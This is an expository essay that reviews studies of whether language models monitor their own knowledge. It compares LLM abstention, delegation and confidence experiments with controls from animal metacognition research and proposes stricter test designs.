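In the main game, the letter for delegating competes with the letters for the answers. If no answer has a high probability, the model may output the delegating letter simply because it is the most probable, which is another form of Hampton's response competition. Ackerman therefore made a version in which the model first outputs only its decision to answer or delegate. If it decides to answer, it receives the question again and answers it.

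Ackerman ran this version on some of the models that had done well in the main game. Their decisions still generally followed their baseline entropy, though less closely. Competition in the output can't explain that remaining effect.

The control is weaker than Hampton's, because his monkeys chose before the test appeared, while the models had already read the whole question. A model could begin to favor one answer internally, and the strength of that tendency could determine whether it opts out. Hampton's readers already disagree about whether using such a signal counts as metacognition.

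### Predicting its own answer

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, measures self-prediction rather than confidence. The model reads that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and must answer again without seeing that answer. If it can work out what it would have said, it should give a different answer. Ackerman compared how often it changed its answer with how often it did so after a neutral message that its response had been lost.

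Several models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Ackerman also checked whether the models were guessing, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain. Models that did well in this game didn't always delegate well, so the two games probably measure different abilities.

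### Learners with a complete record of rewards

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by scoring its answers. Outsiders rarely know which answers scored well, and the scoring may have taught the model to be cautious about certain subjects. But experimenters can record every reward received by an artificial agent that starts from nothing and learns only from rewards.

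*Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence* (Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke, 2025) gave an opt-out task to agents of this kind and to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each system had to learn to distinguish two stimuli that varied in similarity. It received a reward for a correct choice and a punishment for a wrong one, and it could also decline to choose. The researchers measured how often the systems declined as the stimuli became more alike, and reported "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their own uncertainty. The study appeared as a short conference abstract, which gives no figures and doesn't name or date the models.

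Like the dolphin experiment, this experiment can't separate monitoring from reward learning, because the hard pairs were also the ones that led to punishment. The agents could have learned to decline the hard pairs from those punishments alone.

An experimenter can check the associative explanation in the agents by using the record of how often each choice was rewarded after each stimulus to see whether declining follows those rates. The experimenter can also retrain an identical agent without punishing errors on the hard pairs, which is impossible with a monkey that has already learned the task.

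### A study of ChatGPT without an opt-out

In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2026), participants answered each question and then stated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The paper describes this task as following Smith's uncertainty-response paradigm, but participants had no uncertainty response, which would have let them decline a question and avoid the risk of error. The study therefore belongs with research on confidence reports.

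The 60 questions tested general knowledge about Japan and came in three formats. Eighty-seven people answered them in 2023. In December 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, the same questions 87 times.

| Format | People: correct | People: confidence | GPT-4: correct | GPT-4: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 73% | 72% | 87% | 95% |
| Four choices | 73% | 70% | 88% | 97% |
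| Open-ended | 52% | 56% | 78% | 93% |

GPT-4 answered more questions correctly than people did, but its confidence barely fell when the questions got harder. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence does not separate the two. In the four-choice format, AUROC was 0.76 for people and 0.40 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 tended to be more confident when it was wrong. In the other two formats, AUROC did not differ significantly between people and GPT-4.

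The four-choice result is less general than it looks. That format had only 20 questions, and GPT-4 got 88 percent of them right, so each run contained only two or three errors. Running the test 87 times doesn't make up for this, because the same model mostly repeats the same errors. The figure of 0.40 may therefore depend on a couple of questions that GPT-4 confidently got wrong.

### Does confidence cause the opting out?

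Correlations can't show whether a model's confidence affects its decision to decline a question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B, all from 2024 or 2025. The models first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They then saw the same questions with a fifth option for declining and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry.

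GPT-4o declined 57 percent of the questions. Its accuracy rose from 64 percent when it had to answer every question to 69 percent on those it chose to answer. This chosen-forced advantage of about five points is small, given that it declined more than half the questions. With perfect knowledge of its own errors, it would have scored 100 percent on the questions it answered, because it answered fewer than it could get right. Still, the probability GPT-4o had given its original answer was about ten times as strong a predictor of declining as the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of looking up the answer.

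This part of the experiment doesn't exclude response competition, because the fifth option appeared alongside the other four.

Kumaran and colleagues next altered Gemma's internal state, which is a long list of numbers. They calculated the average difference in these numbers between confident and unconfident trials, then added or subtracted it while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 66.5 percent of the questions when they shifted its state toward low confidence and 7 percent when they shifted it toward high confidence.

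The effect is very large, but its interpretation is doubtful. The researchers counted a trial as confident when the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than the option to decline. The difference they extracted therefore included a lower tendency to decline. Adding this difference should make the model decline less even if confidence in the answer played no separate role.

The researchers' last manipulation is more convincing. They told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold, and varied that threshold from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o declined more as the threshold rose, and at each level it declined mainly the questions on which it had originally been unsure. A single graded quantity could therefore guide many different policies without new training, as we would expect of a credence. But GPT-4o applied the rule crudely. When it was 80 percent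 confident and the threshold was about 46 percent, it still declined half the time. Gemma hardly responded to the instruction until the researchers had tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most opt-outs.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer first and decline later, so that the two options did not compete. A model answered and rated its confidence without having been told that it could later withdraw the answer. It was then shown its answer and either kept it or replaced it with "I don't know". Four models answered directly (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B). Four others reasoned step by step first, including a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025.

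The models that answered directly withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Their stated confidence usually predicted withdrawal better than it predicted correctness. Some gap is unsurprising, because luck affects whether an answer is right but not whether the model withdraws it. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted withdrawal but barely predicted correctness. A model's stated confidence can apparently agree with its decisions to withdraw answers without either being a good guide to its errors.

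### Ignoring the stakes

Whether opting out is sensible depends on the penalty for an error. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025, that a correct answer earned one point, declining earned nothing and an error lost anywhere from 0.1 to 100 points. The best policy is the one worked out earlier for monkeys facing timeouts. A model should answer only if it is at least 91 percent sure when the penalty is 10 points, and 99 percent sure when it is 100.

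The models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty. On the hardest question set, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67 percent. At that confidence, answering under a penalty of 10 loses 2.6 points on average, but the model kept answering. When the formula decided instead, using GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, the model's average loss under high penalties, adjusted for their size, fell by more than four fifths. So its stated confidence contained useful information that it didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

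Some of the newest models do decline. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong guesses and lets models abstain. In the test's latest results, on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's page *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but an overall score of 46, while Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. Since Gemini didn't get more questions right, it must have given fewer wrong answers and declined more often. The scores don't show how it chose which questions to decline, and it could have learned to avoid whole topics.

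Models can also make the opposite error and ask for help when doing so guarantees a loss. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small and medium-sized models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families, released between 2024 and 2026. The models could either answer a question themselves or lose points to consult an expert. Every model asked for help more often when its confidence was lower. At the largest deduction, however, a model that consulted the expert scored −0.5 or lower even if the expert was correct, while a model that answered wrongly on its own lost no points. The models still asked for help on 21 to 94 percent of trials.

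The quality of the help had just as little effect on how often the models asked for it. When consulting was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 percent should have increased requests by at least 42 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. The models apparently asked when no answer of their own stood out, regardless of the expected benefit. Difficulty with arithmetic may partly explain this. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning, and even when given all the probabilities and costs, the models picked the better option only 59 to 69 percent of the time.

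In a shorter version of the test, You and colleagues also evaluated 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol from 2026. When the fee for help guaranteed a loss, 16 of the 46 clearly asked for help more than half the time.

### Knowledge of itself or of hard questions?

A model that declines the right questions may be using only information about which questions are hard for language models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for knowledge specific to each model. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku (2024) to GPT-5.2 (2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), a yes-or-no question about whether they could solve a given problem. The answers were confidence reports, and the models had no option to decline a problem.

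On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, the first was barely more likely to succeed, once the researchers allowed for differences in overall ability. Mathematics appeared to be an exception because models with a reasoning mode were solving the problems before saying whether they could.

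Shared knowledge of difficulty is public by Hampton's definition, since another model could use it equally well. Ackerman controlled for what people find hard but not for what other models find hard, so some of the link between a model's record and its delegation could come from this shared knowledge. But Ackerman also found that stated confidence followed surface cues more closely than delegation did, and the model's own entropy less closely. Delegation choices may contain information specific to the model that its yes-or-no reports leave out.

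## What would the animal controls require of evidence from language models?

A language model can decline the right questions because it has learned which questions people and other models find hard, much as Natua may have learned which tones often led to timeouts. Most of the animal controls have counterparts for language models, but applying them requires knowing what takes the place of pellets and timeouts.

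### Training as a history of rewards

As a model learns to predict human text, each error leads to small changes in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In that text, phrases such as "I'm not sure" follow questions about a small-town mayor of the 1920s more often than questions about the capital of France. A model that reproduces this pattern will decline obscure questions, which it would also tend to get wrong because the text contains few passages that answer them.

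In an invented example, half of the questions are about famous people and half about obscure ones. A model gets 90 percent of the famous ones right and 20 percent of the obscure ones, so it scores 55 percent when it must answer every question. When it may decline, it imitates human habits of speech and declines 5 percent of the famous questions and 70 percent of the obscure ones. Its accuracy on the rest is 73 percent, a chosen-forced advantage of 18 points. Yet it declines at random within each group, without any information about whether it knows a particular answer.

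In later training, some developers also reward a model for abstaining or for stating a confidence that matches its accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact reward used in one such case. The researchers asked a model each question in two separate sessions, once for the answer and once for whether it knew the answer. A "yes" earned 2 points if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a "no" earned 1 point either way. If *q* is the chance that the answer is right, "yes" earns 2*q* points on average and "no" earns 1, so "yes" earns more when *q* is above one half. A model can follow this rule by checking whether it has the answer, or by learning which topics it usually gets right, such as film stars, and which it usually gets wrong, such as mayors.

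The table lists tests for language models based on the animal controls. The test in the last row has only a rough animal precedent, in the experiments that disrupted monkeys' brain activity.

| Explanation to exclude | Test | What it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The question looks hard | Compare the model's opt-outs with predictions from the question alone and from other models' accuracy | metacognition |
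| Training rewarded this opt-out on such questions | Use facts and an opt-out response absent from training, and give no feedback | metacognition |
| The model learned a separate cue for each subject | Keep the response and change the domain | metacognition |
| No answer is strong enough to beat the opt-out | Require the decision before any answer is available | metacognition |
| The model has a fixed habit of caution | Change the stakes, and check that the threshold moves while confidence does not | credence |
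| Confidence accompanies opting out but does not cause it | Change the internal confidence signal directly | either, depending on the signal |

The distinction in the last column matters because a model could have a credence without monitoring itself. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.3 to its answer about a mayor because language models usually get such questions wrong. Comparing it with other models would show that it had no special knowledge of itself, but it would still have the credence. A model could also adjust perfectly to new stakes using only public information.

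### Could another model have made the same choices?

Since experimenters cannot balance factual questions across easy and hard trials, the nearest substitute is to measure how well an outsider can predict the model's errors. If the model's opt-outs match its errors more closely than the outsider's predictions do, the opt-outs depend on something particular to that model.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in models' hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these states whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then tried to predict the same model's correctness from a different model's hidden states on the same question. They tested three open models from 2024 on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math questions.

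Across all the questions, another model's hidden states usually predicted a model's correctness about as well as its own did. But any two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical ones, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's well. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that only one of the two models got right. On those, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness about 5 percent better for facts, in all nine combinations of model and question set, but no better for mathematics.

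Selecting these questions probably enlarged the advantage. Suppose a probe that predicts Qwen's success from Llama's hidden states has partly learned to detect Llama's own success. Its predictions would then be more accurate when the two models agree and less accurate when they disagree. Qwen's own probe would look better by comparison, even if Qwen's hidden states held no private signal. But this explanation assumes that Llama's hidden states hold a private signal, so the result still supports the view that at least some of the models carry private information about their factual knowledge.

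A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it when it declines to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined the decisions themselves by training OLMo 3 7B, a small open model from 2025, to answer or abstain on 2,276 trivia questions. The training targets were based on the model's own estimated chance of being right. The trained model was better at choosing which questions to answer than a rule based on surface features, but no better than a rule based on other models' accuracy or a copy trained on a different model's targets. Moon therefore calls what it learned a "difficulty prior" instead of self-knowledge. In a single run with another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, however, training on the model's own targets gave a small advantage.

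Comparisons between models can also err in the opposite direction, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Mahowald and Hu controlled for this resemblance in 21 open models, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They asked each model which sentences were grammatical, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models gave to those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to the other models. The same design would suit opt-outs, where each twin should decline the questions it gets wrong more often than those that only its twin gets wrong.

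Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, proposed a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider could estimate a model's confidence by asking it a question twenty times and counting how often the answer changed, but this takes twenty times as much computation as asking once. A model whose opt-outs were equally accurate after one attempt would meet the standard, unless an outside method did as well with as little computation.

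In one study, four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models did. This shows how surface cues can imitate self-knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about confidence. A model computes how strongly it favors an answer, but a separate step applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model can only infer the temperature from the chosen words.

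Tests in which models predict or explain their own behavior have given mixed results. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behavior from a record of it with a correlation of 0.19, while an outside model reading the same record reached 0.28. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own choices helped predict those choices better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. The second result suggests that models have some private information, though a model that reran its decision while writing the explanation would also have an advantage.

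### Facts and responses that training did not cover

To rule out reward history as an explanation, an experimenter needs to test the model on facts it has only just learned and offer an opt-out response that earlier training has not linked to doubt. The test should also give no feedback, because a model can learn from results in its prompt without any change to its weights.

Park and colleagues came close to this design. They trained small open models on English trivia with the reward described above, and measured how well a model's "yes" and "no" separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong:

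*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of the model's correct answers that it claimed to know, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its wrong answers that it claimed to know. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A model scores 0 if its claims are unrelated to its accuracy, however confident it is.

For Qwen 2.5 3B, a 2024 model, *d*′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02. The published figures imply that its hit rate rose from 23 to 71 percent and its false-alarm rate from 15 to 31 percent. So the model claimed knowledge much more readily, but it also got better at distinguishing when the claim was true. Three commercial models from 2025, which the researchers did not train, had *d*′ values between 0.68 and 0.95.

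These gains could come from learning which trivia subjects are hard, so the researchers also taught a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, facts about invented events. Its accuracy on questions about them rose from about 1 percent to 52 percent, while its *d*′ stayed near 0.20. They then applied their reward to ordinary trivia but never to the invented events, and *d*′ on the invented events rose to 0.65. Human opinions about which questions are hard could hardly have helped, since ordinary text doesn't mention the events.

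Familiar wording could still have served as a cue for the model to claim it knew an answer. The researchers had trained the model on half of the question-and-answer pairs, and its accuracy was about 50 percent, so the test probably included both halves. A stronger test would include every question in the earlier training but give the answers to only half of them. Familiar wording would then not predict whether the model had learned the answer.

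Park and colleagues also changed the response by telling the models to answer "I don't know" when they did not know, a format that the reward in training had never covered. The trained 3B model's choice to answer or abstain matched its correctness on 78 percent of questions, compared with 60 percent before training. Part of this gain came from higher accuracy, which rose from 35 to 41 percent in the same format. "I don't know" is also a poor choice for ruling out the influence of human text, because people ordinarily use the phrase to express ignorance. An arbitrary symbol would be better, although the experimenters would first have to teach the model what it does.

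The researchers report that the improvement carried over to other question sets and languages. This is useful evidence of transfer, but all of those tests involved recalling facts. A more demanding test would teach the symbol on factual questions and then offer it in arithmetic or in judging the density of dots. *Masked by Consensus* gives a reason to expect poor transfer in such a test, because it found the private signal for facts but not for mathematics.

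Moon's trained model failed after a much smaller change. At a required confidence of 75 percent, it answered about 1 percent of the questions, but it answered more than 93 percent when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. The model may have learned a response tied to the wording of the prompt, since a request for brevity should not affect a general ability to detect ignorance.

### Deciding before an answer is available

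For a model taking a multiple-choice test, the simplest counterpart of Hampton's early choice is to show the question, have the model decide whether to answer, and only then show the options.

Results from Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this would be hard for at least one model. The researchers tried to predict Gemma 3 27B's confidence from its hidden states. Just before the model answered, its hidden states accounted for 58 percent of the variation in the confidence implied by its answer probabilities and 39 percent of the variation in its stated confidence. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the hidden states accounted for almost none of either.

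Ashuach and colleagues, by contrast, could predict correctness from the question alone. This may be because their models had to produce the answer themselves, so success depended on recall. Gemma was answering obscure questions with four options and may often have picked whichever looked plausible, in which case its confidence would depend on the options. An early decision is therefore a fair test only if the model could answer without seeing the options.

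Even without options, a model may begin to favor an answer as it reads the question, or work one out step by step before deciding. Experimenters can turn off visible reasoning or make the decision the model's first output, but an answer may still have begun to form. They can use a probe to check whether the model's answer can already be predicted from its hidden states. If it can, the early decision has not excluded response competition.

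### Do the stakes change the threshold?

A model with a credence should be able to combine it with any set of payoffs. Suppose a right answer earns *c* points, a wrong one loses *w*, and abstaining earns *a*. The model should answer when its chance *p* of being right satisfies

*p* > (*a* + *w*) / (*c* + *w*)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above 70 percent. Raising the penalty to 100 moves this threshold to 99.4 percent, and raising the reward for abstaining to 40 makes answering pointless at any confidence. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5 mini with these payoffs, in which the reward for abstaining affected the model's choice of when to answer far more than the penalty did. The model may have responded to the suggestion that abstaining was desirable without calculating what it was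 worth.

Moon tested the effect of suggesting abstention separately from the effect of the stakes, using 12 versions of four small open models, taken at three stages of their later training. The prompt told a model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a threshold *t*, and stated that an abstention would earn *t* points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. At a threshold of 75 percent, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91 percent. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

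On its own, that flat result could come from models with very low confidence, since a model that gives almost every answer less than a 50 percent chance of being correct should abstain at every threshold. Low confidence does not as easily explain the results without the extra line, where abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose. In the worst case, for about 40 percent of the questions, a model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one. A model with fixed credences that applied the threshold correctly could not make those choices, although the stated threshold might have changed its credences.

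A model could also have usable credences but fail to apply the rule. Moon checked this by showing each model its own earlier answer, stating the probability that the answer was correct, and asking whether to give it. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, compared with 0.18 when the prompt gave only the numbers and no question. Two larger models did better with their own answers present, but their real abstentions still barely changed with the threshold. A failure to adjust to the stakes is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks credences.

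The test also requires confidence to stay the same when the stakes change. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, as it should. But the models kept answering even when the researchers explicitly told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. This result is equally consistent with a stable estimate that doesn't influence the decision and with a habit of stating similar numbers.

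GPT-4o's threshold moved when Kumaran and colleagues changed the instructions. They conclude that its underlying confidence stayed essentially the same, but their main measure of confidence came from an earlier session with no threshold, so the new instructions could not have affected it. The confidence they measured during the task did vary with the instructions.

This variation need not mean that the model's beliefs changed. Suppose it gives four answers probabilities of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent. If a high threshold then leads it to put half of its probability on abstaining, the four answers fall to 30, 10, 5 and 5 percent, but the best answer is still three times as likely as the next. A better measure would divide each answer's probability by the total for all four, which gives the best answer 60 percent in both cases. Researchers could also train a probe on trials with no option to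 abstain and use it to measure the model's confidence as the threshold changes.

### Changing confidence from the inside

When Kumaran and colleagues shifted Gemma's hidden states from low toward high confidence, the model opted out far less often. However, the direction of that shift was partly a direction away from the opt-out response itself.

The small change in Gemma's accuracy also makes it doubtful that the push changed only confidence. Between the two extremes, accuracy on the questions it answered went only from 59 to 54 percent. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it would have been right on about half of the extra questions it declined in the low-confidence condition. The intervention therefore changed how often Gemma declined far more than it changed which questions it declined. Lowering its confidence in every answer equally would produce this pattern, but so would simply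 making the opt-out more attractive.

The researchers attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the best answer, and 26 percent to a change in the rule connecting confidence with abstention. But Gemma abstained whenever abstaining was the most probable option. Measuring the shift is therefore almost the same as measuring the decision on a finer scale, so the shift would account for much of the effect whatever caused the effect.

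In a cleaner experiment, researchers would find the confidence signal on trials with no opt-out by comparing hidden states before confident and unconfident answers to similar questions. They would then change that signal on opt-out trials. If the signal represents confidence, changing it should also affect how much the model bets and whether it requests a hint, without changing its preferred answer. The change should not affect how often the model chooses the same opt-out symbol for an unrelated reason, such as an instruction to choose it whenever a question mentions a color. If the change made the model choose the symbol more or less often in every context, the signal would be a preference for the symbol.

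Experimenters also need to know what the signal tracks. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, who found a mechanism that makes a model decline by default. Signals that a name is familiar suppress this mechanism, and the model then answers. The researchers could make a model decline or invent an answer by intervening on the mechanism. The experiment shows that the mechanism can cause a model to opt out, but it depends on whether the model recognizes a name, and a model may recognize an actor's name without knowing where he was born.

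#### Can a model detect the interference itself?

Other experimenters alter a model's hidden states and test whether it notices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reexamined a test in which some models had reported an injected "thought". They added a condition that left the hidden states alone but began the prompt with instructions to obsess over a topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

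Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may have detected only that something was unusual. Hampton's trials without a picture raise a similar problem, since his monkeys could have declined those trials because the missing picture was unusual.

Combining the two designs would give a close counterpart to erasing a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses. A model would read an invented name with a number, followed by unrelated text, and then choose whether to take a test on the number. The experimenters would damage the hidden states that store the number on some trials, and do equal damage to states that store something irrelevant on others. The text would be identical on every trial. If the model declined the test mainly when it had lost the number, neither the prompt nor a general response to damage could explain its choices.

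### Where the analogy with animals fails

A monkey can learn from every trial of an experiment, but a model's weights usually stay fixed during testing, so an experimenter can prevent learning between trials by starting each question in a new session. The experimenter can also ask the same model a question with and without an opt-out without the first attempt affecting the second, whereas a monkey's chosen and forced trials are always different events.

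It is hard to check what a language model learned before the experiment. A laboratory can record every pellet and timeout that a monkey receives in its task, but a question that looks new to outsiders may have appeared many times in a commercial model's training data. Fully open models help because their developers publish the training data. Moon found 86 test questions that overlapped with the published data from the models' later training, and removing them changed none of the main conclusions. But nobody can search open data for every passage that might have indirectly taught a model that questions about mayors are hard.

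The penalties also differ, because a monkey has to sit through a timeout, whereas a model in these tests is only told that it would lose points. A monkey that ignores a large penalty may not mind waiting, while a model that ignores one may have misread the instructions, failed at the arithmetic or followed a trained habit of answering. Experimenters can make the penalty real by training the model on it, but this gives the model a new history of rewards.

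The largest advantage of language models is that researchers can read and change their internal states. Park and colleagues, for example, restored only the largest tenth of the weight changes that training had produced in the 1.5B model, and recovered about three quarters of the improvement in *d*′. This kind of experiment, which no one can do with a trained monkey, could help show whether the training strengthened a signal the model already had or built new associations with particular subjects.

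Access to internal states does not resolve the disagreement about what counts as metacognition. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition. They report that researchers often use the word for a model that merely reviews and revises its output. A stricter tradition requires privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates with hunger, since people know they are hungry without observing their own behavior. But associative theorists use hunger as an example of an internal state that an animal can respond to without metacognition.

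Singh and colleagues therefore require more than private information for metacognition. They think one of the model's states must also represent another. They imagine a rule that makes a model report interference whenever the numbers in its hidden state become unusually large. The reports could be accurate and depend on information that no outsider had, but the rule would work like any other detector. They admit they have no direct test for representation of this kind, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

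The animal controls suggest what would make a model's opting out stronger evidence. A signal that means "I do not know this" should respond to different kinds of ignorance, such as a forgotten fact or a damaged memory, and the model should use it for several purposes. Experimenters should also be able to separate the signal from the cues that usually accompany ignorance. For example, they could ask for a birthplace the model doesn't know, using a familiar name, and then for one it has just learned, using an unfamiliar name. A model that responds only to familiarity would answer the first question and decline the second, while one that detects whether it has the answer would do the reverse.
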